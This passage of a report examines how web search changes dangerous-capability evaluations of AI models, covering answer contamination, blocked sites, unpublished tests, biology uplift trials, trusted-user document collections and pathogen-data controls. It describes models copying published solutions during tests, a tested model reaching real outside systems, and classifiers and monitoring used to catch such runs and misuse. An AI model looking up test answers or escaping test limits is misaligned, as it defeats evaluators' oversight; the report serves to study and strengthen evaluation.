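ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with tools for using websites and running code, provides further evidence from biology. SecureBio chose ten questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. An attacker could find the same publications, so these look-ups are fair to count. But with only ten questions, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

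Choosing questions that o3 fails also favours any model compared with o3. But SecureBio chose 15 hard virology questions in a similar way, and the agent failed those just as o3 did. That makes it more likely that better searching, not just the choice of questions, produced the gain on the literature questions. SecureBio's overall impression was that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that benefit from finding and analysing several sources, and matched it on other tasks.

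Access to a published answer doesn't guarantee a better score. On PaperBench, which asks models to reproduce AI research papers from scratch, OpenAI saw no gain from browsing, although code for the papers was online. When answers are published, testers should check for copying rather than assume it happened.

Search can also cause a model's correct answers to be marked wrong. When OpenAI asked deep research about the children of a well-known person, the model could correctly name more children than the outdated answer key listed. ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on a set of short factual questions, partly because its more thorough research turned up possible errors in the key. Testers who correct only for copying will miss cases where search wrongly lowers the score.

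### Keeping the answers out of reach

The simplest remedy is to turn search off. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent's capture-the-flag tests to prevent the model from looking up solutions. Given the deep research results, this probably reduced accuracy on those challenges only slightly. Turning search off would be a poor choice for tests about known flaws, because attackers can use published information. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to test models with the best available tools.

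Blocking particular sites leaves most of the web available. Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for every site that held a solution or source code for each challenge, repeated this until the list seemed complete, and blocked every site on it. They also blocked any page that contained the flag or the challenge's name, apart from a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating afterwards. Someone has to keep such a list up to date, because a solution can appear on a new site at any time.

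Blocking can also remove too much. A site that has the solution to one challenge may also have hundreds of pages that teach general methods, and blocking the site removes them all. For ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues blocked a public site where scientists share laboratory protocols. This stopped the model from copying the original protocols, but a real attacker could read the site. Blocking individual pages would remove less, but testers would need to identify many more addresses.

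Testers can instead replace the live web with a collection they control. In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast benchmark scores from descriptions of the experiments, with names and results removed. They first let GPT-5 use its built-in web search. In an audit, they found that about 70% of the test's source papers had become identifiable, so the model could have read the results it was supposed to predict.

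The new search tool covered a large archive of research papers but excluded the papers each question was based on. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points without search and 14.0 with it. Qwen3-32B, a weaker open-weight model, did slightly worse with search, its average error rising from 19.6 points to 20.8. GPT-5 ran about three searches per question with varied wording, while Qwen3 usually ran one or none. Search therefore helped GPT-5 a little and didn't help Qwen3, and GPT-5 had most of its lead over Qwen3 without search.

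The controlled tool returned at most two papers per query and allowed up to four queries, so it may have understated what GPT-5 could find with a real search engine. A controlled collection can still contain the answer if another paper repeats it, and Park and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out such indirect leaks.

They checked the result on papers so new that search engines had not yet indexed them. They allowed live search again and discarded any forecast for which GPT-5 had found the paper itself. On 79 results from 52 new papers, GPT-5's average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, very close to the earlier figures. This makes it unlikely that leaked results explain GPT-5's accuracy. However, search engines soon index new papers, so the method works only for a short time and needs a steady supply of new tasks.

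A developer testing for dangerous capabilities could save an offline copy of the parts of the web an attacker would likely use and remove the test's answers from it. This takes more work than blocking a list of sites, and the copy will lack some pages that matter. Models under test reached real outside systems in 2026, as CSIS describes, which strengthens the case for offline copies.

### Tasks that nobody has published

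If an answer was never online, testers don't need to hide it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a test based on this principle, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote down laboratory procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to significantly change at least several steps. For each procedure, they wrote three questions that introduce a realistic mistake and describe the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong.

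Wallace and colleagues report that scientists submitted more than 100 procedures and that the team kept 52 after experts checked them. Twelve other experts then answered one question per procedure. OpenAI treats a score of 36.4%, that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a warning sign.

A model that can search the web during a test like TroubleshootingBench can find methods and background facts but no ready-made answer. If search raises a model's score a lot on ProtocolQA but not at all on TroubleshootingBench, the model may have been finding the original protocols behind the ProtocolQA questions. The two tests also differ in difficulty and subject, so this comparison would be weak evidence at best.

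Unpublished tests tend to be small because each question takes an expert's time. On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5's main reasoning model scored one percentage point more than o3. With 52 questions, a score near 36% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so this difference is almost no evidence of which model is better. Outsiders also can't inspect the questions, so they have to trust the developer that they are sound.

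Live search also makes it hard to keep test questions private, because a model may type parts of them into a search engine. OpenAI decided against browsing in a test based on its own unpublished code because the code might leak onto the internet. Searching an offline copy of the web would avoid this risk.

Tests that use unpublished tasks can also underestimate the help available to an attacker. Someone following a well-known procedure can often find other people's accounts of what went wrong. TroubleshootingBench requires procedures that aren't online, which makes such accounts less useful. It is a good test of whether a model can solve an unfamiliar problem, but a developer worried about well-documented procedures should also run tests in which the model can read about them.

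### Checking transcripts and reporting the result

Even with blocked sites and private questions, testers need to read what the model did. For ProtocolQA with browsing, OpenAI used a list of blocked sites, a classifier (a model trained to sort items into categories) to flag runs with signs of cheating, and people to review every flagged run. The classifier and reviewers catch leaks that get past the list. But people review only flagged runs, so they may never see a subtle hint that the classifier missed. Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a hint, and the developer has to decide whether to drop a run that contains one, count it as a failure or repeat it.

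These decisions can change a score by many points, so readers need to know how the developer made them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other groups. Among other things, a report should state:

- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were active
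- how the testers drew out its best performance
- how many runs they did and how uncertain the scores are
- results under alternative test conditions
- how people did on the test, and how their test differed from the model's
- what result would show that the model has, or lacks, the capability of concern.

The item on alternative conditions is especially relevant to search, since a score with browsing is hard to interpret unless we also know how the same model scores without it. The rest of the set-up should also stay the same. OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools for a research version of deep research to improve its capture-the-flag performance without browsing, but didn't do this for the runs with browsing. Comparing the two scores would therefore make search look less useful than it was. The company's figures for the released version don't have this problem.

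The exact version tested matters for a similar reason. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product's behaviour apparently changed. It began answering after one short step of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches, and it scored below o3 on part of the test. A reader who saw only the score might have concluded that search was useless for those questions.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could therefore follow it closely while using a badly contaminated test. Its summary checklist also has no separate question about answers found through search. Developers could fill this gap by stating which search tool they used, which sites they blocked, how many runs found an answer by searching, and the scores with those runs included, dropped and counted as failures. If publishing the list of blocked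 sites would help someone find dangerous material, developers could follow STREAM's advice for sensitive details and show the list to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would publicly confirm what it had seen.

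## Whether a model with search helps people more than search alone

Even a score free of copied answers measures only what a model does by itself. The third view depends on how many tasks people complete with ordinary search (condition C) and how many they complete with search and the model (condition D). Researchers measure both in human uplift trials and have run several in biology.

### How an uplift trial works

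Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about and divide them at random into two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one also gets a model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders mark the work without knowing which group it came from. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in results too large to be due to chance must come from access to the model.

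The gap between people offered the model with search and people given search alone is an average that includes those who hardly used the model. It also applies only to the people, tasks, time limit and models in the trial. A small trial can easily miss a large effect, and a short one can't show what a patient attacker would achieve. Refusals make a model look less useful than it would be without them. Better models may also be available by the time the results are published.

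Researchers have to keep the search-only group from using AI, including the AI-written summaries in search results. They also have to decide whether the model under test can search. If it can't, participants can still find pages and paste them into the chat, but the results may understate what they could do with a model that searches on its own.

### The first trials, in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early exercise for the research organisation RAND, using models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and one of two unnamed models. Three extra teams with less relevant experience also had a model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours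 on it.

Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 on biology and 1 on operations gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

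The main teams with one model scored on average 0.12 points higher than those with only the internet, and those with the other model scored 0.56 points lower. Chance could easily explain both gaps (p = 0.87 and p = 0.25). Only four teams had the internet alone, so a two-point change in one team's score would have moved that group's average by half a point. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model.

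Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". RAND's exercise was far too small to establish that. Mouton and colleagues say that the models' worrying outputs mostly matched information already on the internet, but they advise monitoring newer models.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 students and 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience. All participants could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The five written tasks typically took about three hours in total. With GPT-4, average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students.

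OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect, but this depended on how it analyzed the results. It compared the groups on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students, for up to 50 comparisons. With that many, a few will probably look significant by chance, so researchers require stronger evidence for each. A standard correction for 50 comparisons would lower the cut-off for p from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI notes that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. Such corrections prevent false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm.

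The trial is also weak evidence that experts gain more than students, because the experts used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and lost time to its refusals. OpenAI switched off the model's browsing for both groups as a security measure, and it accepts that browsing could have made the model noticeably more useful. So the trial compared search alone with search plus a model that couldn't look things up, rather than a retrieval-augmented one.

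### Clearer gains on written tasks

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a clearer effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, says that each group had only 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A study with groups that small can reliably detect only large effects.

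Anthropic has also tested people with more training. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that biologists with doctorate-level expertise did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial with 33 such experts, in which plans written with a model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for plans written with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Experts can thus gain a good deal on written tasks, even though they know more than novices to begin with.

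In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. Ten people without science backgrounds worked on the question sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming skills, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. People with models could use several at once, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. They used Deep Research on 37.5% of tasks, so this trial comes closer to condition D than OpenAI's did.

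Access to models multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times as accurate, but the figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers with wrong ones. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high, or a gain of roughly 12 percentage points. The effect is large and the interval excludes zero gain, but ten people answered most of the questions, and a different ten might have produced a noticeably different figure.

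On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with both the internet and models. Experts using the internet scored 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90, so the experts might have matched or beaten the novices with models given the same amount of time.

A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. Contamination can therefore affect people in an uplift trial as well as models. Because both groups can search, it could raise either group's score.

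### A trial in a physical laboratory

Written tasks leave out the physical work. In 2024, Anthropic tried to measure whether a model helps with that work by having eight people do basic laboratory procedures. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for a model to help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The tasks together modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Hong and colleagues told participants what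 to achieve but not how to do it, and let them try as often as they liked.

The trial's one main outcome, registered before it began, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

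The difference in percentage points is more informative, with a rough 95% interval from 10 points lower with models to 7 points higher. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that success would rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, but a gain that large looks very unlikely for these participants and models.

The low success rates made smaller effects hard to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which could matter if many people were attempting an attack.

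After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA, and estimated that models make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that models help at all. The estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance because Hong and colleagues chose it after learning how few people had succeeded.

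They also found signs of partial progress. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished everything, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The researchers divided four tasks into 22 steps in total, and a larger share of the model group reached every step but one. People who got further in the eight weeks might have finished with more time, but the trial ended too soon to tell.

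Refusals are less likely to explain the small effect here than in OpenAI's student group, because the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Lack of skill with the models is harder to rule out. All participants had four hours of training with them, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

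### Why written and laboratory results differ

The table compares results for which both groups' scores are available.

| Trial | People | Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding | About 5% correct | Just over 17% correct |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview card | 33 experts | Written protocols | 0.37 of full marks | 0.64 of full marks |
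| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% completed all | 5.2% completed all |
| Hong and colleagues | The same 153 | Growing cells | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |

Both novice trials offered models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference between the trials.

An obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill, which text can't supply. This is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it. For laboratory work, we can multiply the earlier chances of finding the right text (*f*) and using it correctly (*u*) by *h*, the chance of carrying out the work by hand once the plan is right:

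chance of success = *f* × *u* × *h*.

Suppose a model raises *f* × *u* from 20% to 60% and leaves *h* at 10%. Success then rises from 2% to 6%. The gain is only 4 percentage points rather than 40 because the manual work is difficult, but people with the model are still three times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate puts this ratio below about 2.6 for a typical laboratory task. So if their estimate is right, the models must also have helped less with *f* and *u* than in this example.

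One likely reason is that ordinary search is already good for learning basic laboratory skills. More people in the search-only group grew cells successfully than Hong and colleagues had expected, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like, while a chatbot's description may be less useful to someone who has never seen them. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, by contrast, are hard to answer by searching, so people score low with search alone and a model could improve their scores a lot.

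The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch, often suggesting wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no better at requesting the right ones. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

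Written tasks may also overstate the benefit, because a participant can hand in a model's answer without understanding it. In the laboratory, participants had to act on the answer and often work out why the result was wrong. A large gain on written tasks is therefore good evidence that a model helps people produce plans, but much weaker evidence that it helps them carry those plans out.

### What the trials mean for the third view

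These trials bear on the third view more directly than any benchmark does, because they compare people who have a model with people who have only search. They also show that a developer who relies on a model's own score can overestimate how well novices will do with it. Zhang and colleagues found that the best model working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices who could use several models scored 25.3%. Some of the novices apparently rejected good advice or asked poor questions.

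Supporters of testing models with every tool can reply that novices could learn to leave more of the work to the model. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. If more novices deferred in this way, uplift could grow even with no change in the models. This argument is weaker for laboratory work, where a person still has to do the manual steps and notice when something has gone wrong.

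The evidence so far supports the third view's claim that a model can score high on a test but help people only slightly more than search does. But the gain over search was often large on written tasks, so the evidence doesn't justify assuming it is small. The trials also provide little evidence about current models. Hong and colleagues held their last session in August 2025 and published their results six months later.

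### Where the gain comes from

In the invented example, a model lets people solve 25 more tasks than they could with search alone. The gain would be the same whether the model knew facts that the users couldn't find, found better pages than they would have, or explained pages they had already found and corrected their mistakes.

The best remedy depends on the source of the gain. If the gain comes mostly from knowledge in the weights, a developer could reduce it by filtering the training data. If it comes from better searching, restricting the search tool would help. If the model is mainly good at explaining documents that users already have, neither remedy would help much, and the developer would have to rely on refusals and monitoring.

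Zhang and colleagues found a little evidence on this in a long virology task, though they did not set out to test it. They gave every participant the key paper at the start. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. This was the only one of the eight task sets where models gave no clear benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper removed the need to search for it. If so, a large part of the models' benefit in the other task sets came from finding information.

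That is possible, but one task with about 15 participants can't establish it. The researchers also left part of the instructions out of the version they gave people, and only the participants, not the models, started with the paper. The task may also have suited models less well than the other tasks did.

Participants' own reports don't settle how the models helped either, because people may not notice which kind of help improved their answers. They most often chose explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help (35% of responses), followed by finding information (25%), and only 12% chose spotting errors. Yet when Zhang and colleagues used language models to classify participants' written responses, access to models was associated with a large increase in the correction of major errors.

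Usage records alone can't establish whether more help from a model improves results. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. That could mean the extra help was useless, or that people who were struggling asked for more of it. Randomly assigning access to a model solves this problem for the model as a whole, and researchers could do the same for each kind of help.

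### A trial with added arms

To separate the sources, researchers would need a second model trained the same way as the first but without text on the tasks' subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models show that this is feasible at a small scale. Every arm (a group of participants who get one form of help) would have ordinary search without AI. The scores below are invented, but the first and last match conditions C and D in the earlier example.

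| Arm | Additional help | Tasks solved out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone (C) | None | 50 |
| Finder | The filtered model searches and passes on whole pages without comment | 55 |
| Filtered adviser | The filtered model searches, explains and answers questions | 68 |
| Full model (D) | The unfiltered model searches, explains and answers questions | 75 |

Each arm adds one kind of help to the arm before it. The finder's 5 extra tasks come from better searching, because participants get only pages that anyone could have opened. The filtered adviser adds 13 more by explaining those pages and applying them to the problem. The full model adds another 7, which must come from the extra knowledge in its weights, including any better searches this knowledge makes possible. The three gains add up to 25, which equals D minus C.

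The 7 tasks show what the knowledge adds when the model can also search, but not what it would add if the model couldn't look anything up. A fifth arm could test this by giving people the full model with its search tool switched off, much as OpenAI did in 2024. If these people solved 74 tasks, the model's own search tool would be adding only one, and disabling it would barely reduce the help available to an attacker.

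Researchers could run a cheaper experiment that compares only three conditions: search alone, the full model without its search tool, and the full model with it. This would need no specially trained model and would show whether connecting a model to the web makes it more useful to people who can already search. It wouldn't separate the effects of the model's knowledge from those of its explanations.

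Small gains take many more participants to detect. Suppose each person does one task and either passes or fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 50% and 75%, researchers would need about 55 people per arm. For pass rates of 68% and 75%, they would need about 650 per arm, or 2,600 across the four arms. They would need fewer if each person did several tasks, or if they scored partial progress as Hong and colleagues did. Moving people between arms would also help, but someone who has learned a method from the full model will remember it when working with search alone.

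Researchers could run a low-risk version of this test by filtering out text about repairing mechanical clocks and asking novices to get broken ones running again. This would test explanation and manual work together. But clock repairers have published many guides and videos, so search alone might do better there than in a field where experts write down less of what they know.

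## Who controls the sources a model can search

A restriction on a model's search tool reduces the help an attacker gets only if it stays in place after release. A model that solves 30 of the 100 invented tasks without search and 70 with search is therefore more worrying if its developer publishes the weights than if the developer runs the model as a service.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer that hosts a model chooses its search engine or document collection, and can block sites, log every query, and have a classifier check each page before the model reads it. If these controls keep hazardous text away from the model, an attacker will get results closer to 30 than to 70.

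The controls don't stop a user from finding a page with an ordinary browser and pasting it into the chat. A developer that relies on the lower score therefore has to check all the text that reaches the model, not just what its own search tool fetches. A developer that hosts the model can do this, because pasted text also passes through its servers.

Logs help only if someone can pick out the dangerous queries. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a monitoring system flags 90% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

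The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor accounts and vet people who want access to advanced capabilities. It also describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, among other AI tools. Developers prohibit such use, so hosting a model doesn't keep out every dangerous user.

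The lack of a built-in search tool doesn't show what an open-weight model could do with one, and users can add their own. The developer won't see their queries and can't withdraw the model later, because it can't delete downloaded copies. An open-weight release should therefore be judged by its score with search, with some allowance for better tools in the future.

### A collection for trusted users

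Because their filtered models can answer from supplied text, O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance* that a developer hosting such a model could keep dual-use texts in a separate database and let the model search it only when working for a trusted user. The model would then give informed answers to a vaccine researcher but lack knowledge of the subject when responding to an anonymous user.

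An attacker who got past the model's refusals would gain little, as with unlearning. The developer could also end one person's access to a text without retraining the model.

Restricting who can search a collection through a model works only if the same texts are not freely available elsewhere. Suppose a locksmiths' association puts its manuals in a collection that the model can search only for licensed locksmiths. If someone posts one of the manuals on a public forum, an unlicensed user can paste the relevant page into the chat, and the model will use it just as well. The model's ability to work from supplied text, which makes the collection useful to locksmiths, also lets other users get around the restriction once a text is public.

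Circuit breaking might partly solve this problem, since it stopped filtered models from using supplied passages. A developer could offer the public a filtered model with circuit breaking and give trusted users the same model without it. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. The developer would also have to keep the weights of both versions secret.

The model must also lack the knowledge itself. A filter can miss documents, and a more capable model may work out a missing fact from permitted material. Closed-book tests are well suited to checking whether the model has the knowledge. Trusted users need a model that works well from documents. Supplied text makes up for missing facts better than for missing knowledge of long procedures, so a legitimate researcher might get a less useful assistant than one trained on the subject.

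Someone also has to decide which users to trust. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of checks on users, inspired by the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) matches access to the risk of each tool and gives criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate. Both proposals concern specialised biological tools rather than language models with document collections, but checking users is much the same task in either case. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans something closer to a trusted-user collection, with tiered access to the data and tools on its pandemic preparedness platform.

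Vetting also makes monitoring more practical. Suppose the collection has 2,000 vetted users, one of whom is an attacker who got through the checks. With the same error rates as before, the monitoring system would flag about two innocent users and probably the attacker, so staff could investigate every case. The false alarm rate would probably be higher in practice, because a biologist's ordinary queries look more suspicious than most people's.

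### Proposals to limit hazardous biological data

A developer can't keep a text exclusive to its own collection if a journal or public database also offers it. Some researchers want to control hazardous data before it reaches the open web. After a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a statement calling for controls on access to data. Building on that statement, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. Euronews (2026) presented the proposal as a call from more than 100 researchers, but the paper has 12 authors, and the researchers who endorsed the earlier statement don't necessarily support its specific plan.

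*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed version. Its evidence comes from biological AI models, which train on material such as genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and the models did poorly on some tests about viruses. When several of the paper's authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting sequences it hadn't seen. Leaving data out of training can therefore reduce a model's abilities, but if the data is public, someone else can train the model on it later.

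They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
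| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening beforehand |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can run programs on the data but take away only results that pass a check. OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to analyse health records in England, works this way. A trusted-user collection would need a similar check on the model's answers, since a vetted user could otherwise ask the model to quote the documents and then pass the text on to others.

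The proposal would do little to stop a language model from finding hazardous text. It covers only newly created data, so data already online would stay there. The examples in its tiers are mostly sequences and measurements, not the laboratory methods and troubleshooting advice that a model might explain to a novice. It would be more useful against an expert who wants to train a specialised biological model.

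The tiers also depend on the assumption that a model needs data on how a virus behaves, not just its genetic sequence, to predict traits such as transmissibility. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to test this assumption, and they acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences are also enough for the most dangerous predictions, strict controls on data about viral behavior would achieve much less.

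Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could make it safer to publish model weights, because attackers would lack the data to retrain the models. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues partly support this. Their filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues think a shortage of good training data may become an attacker's main obstacle, and they note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But an attacker who wants one fact may need only a search tool and one public page.

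### Objections from open science

The worry that restrictions will slow research predates current AI. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Seeking Security* (2004) discussed withholding pathogen genomes and were deeply concerned that doing so would hold back science. Experience with human genetic data suggests their concern was reasonable. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use such data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and hard or impossible to appeal.

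They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear rules for all scientists, including those in private companies. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. This would deal with the worst complaints about the existing committees, but only if the new bodies had enough staff to meet their deadlines. Secure computing is also expensive, so they want Congress to fund a shared system that small laboratories could use. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could publish the data abroad.

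Outbreaks are a harder problem. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to recognise the emergency in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread.

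A rule that lifted restrictions automatically would be faster. It could apply as soon as a health authority reported that a new virus was spreading between people, and a panel could decide afterwards whether to restore any restrictions. An attacker could then use the data too, but delaying vaccine work in the first weeks of a pandemic could cause a great many deaths, so the automatic rule seems better.

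Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that many scientists think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers. It also says the danger is limited partly because there is little good data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as virulence. Bloomfield and colleagues could use the same scarcity to argue for controls, since it will end once someone produces and publishes the data. If the missing data is what limits attackers, there is a good case for deciding, before the data exists, who may have it, but that case doesn't extend to data that is already public.

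### When adding search should trigger a new evaluation

A developer may release a model without search and connect it to the web months later. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies again after a significant change to a model's release if there is also a plausible chance that the model will reach a threshold whose risks the existing safeguards don't address. Its examples of significant changes are adding major new features, allowing users to train the model further, and releasing the weights. If it is unclear whether the rule applies, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

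The framework doesn't specify whether search is a significant feature, and the answer should depend on the earlier tests. If OpenAI had already tested a model with an equally good search tool, those results would still be valid after it offered search to the public. If it had run only closed-book tests, a score of 30 would not show how capable the product was, since it might score 70 with search. A developer can avoid much of the retesting by turning search on in the original evaluation, as OpenAI's commitment to the best available scaffolds already implies.

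Later changes to retrieval can also make an evaluation out of date. A developer might connect the model to a publisher's archive that the open web doesn't include, train it to search better, or unblock sites it had blocked during testing. Repeating every expert study after each change would be excessive, so the developer could first rerun its automated tests with the old and new tools. If the threshold was 60 and the score rose from 40 to 45, no further work would be needed. If the score rose from 57 to 62, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed or commission a deeper study.

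Access to sources can change without any decision by the developer, such as when someone leaks a restricted document. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk under its Frontier Governance Framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. A developer that relied on limiting a collection to trusted users could list a leak of its contents as one of those conditions, so that a leak would prompt a new assessment.

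Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a poor trigger for this purpose. OpenAI notes that the Frontier Governance Framework depends on legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't. Adding a search tool uses almost no training compute, so a model below such a threshold would stay below it even if search raised its score from 30 to 70.

The same problem arises when a company builds a product on someone else's open-weight model and adds a specialist document collection. That company knows what the collection contains and can test the model with it, while the original developer may not know that the product exists. If a law assigned duties only to companies that did a lot of further training, the company that built the product would have none. The law would cover that company if it also applied to those that gave a model access to hazardous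 material not freely available online.

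## How thresholds are set and which baseline they use

Two evaluators can agree on every score in the invented example and still disagree about whether the model needs stronger safeguards, because their thresholds are worded differently. AI companies write most capability thresholds themselves, and the wording differs on whether a model's tools count and on what help the company assumes people would have without the model.

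### What the companies have written

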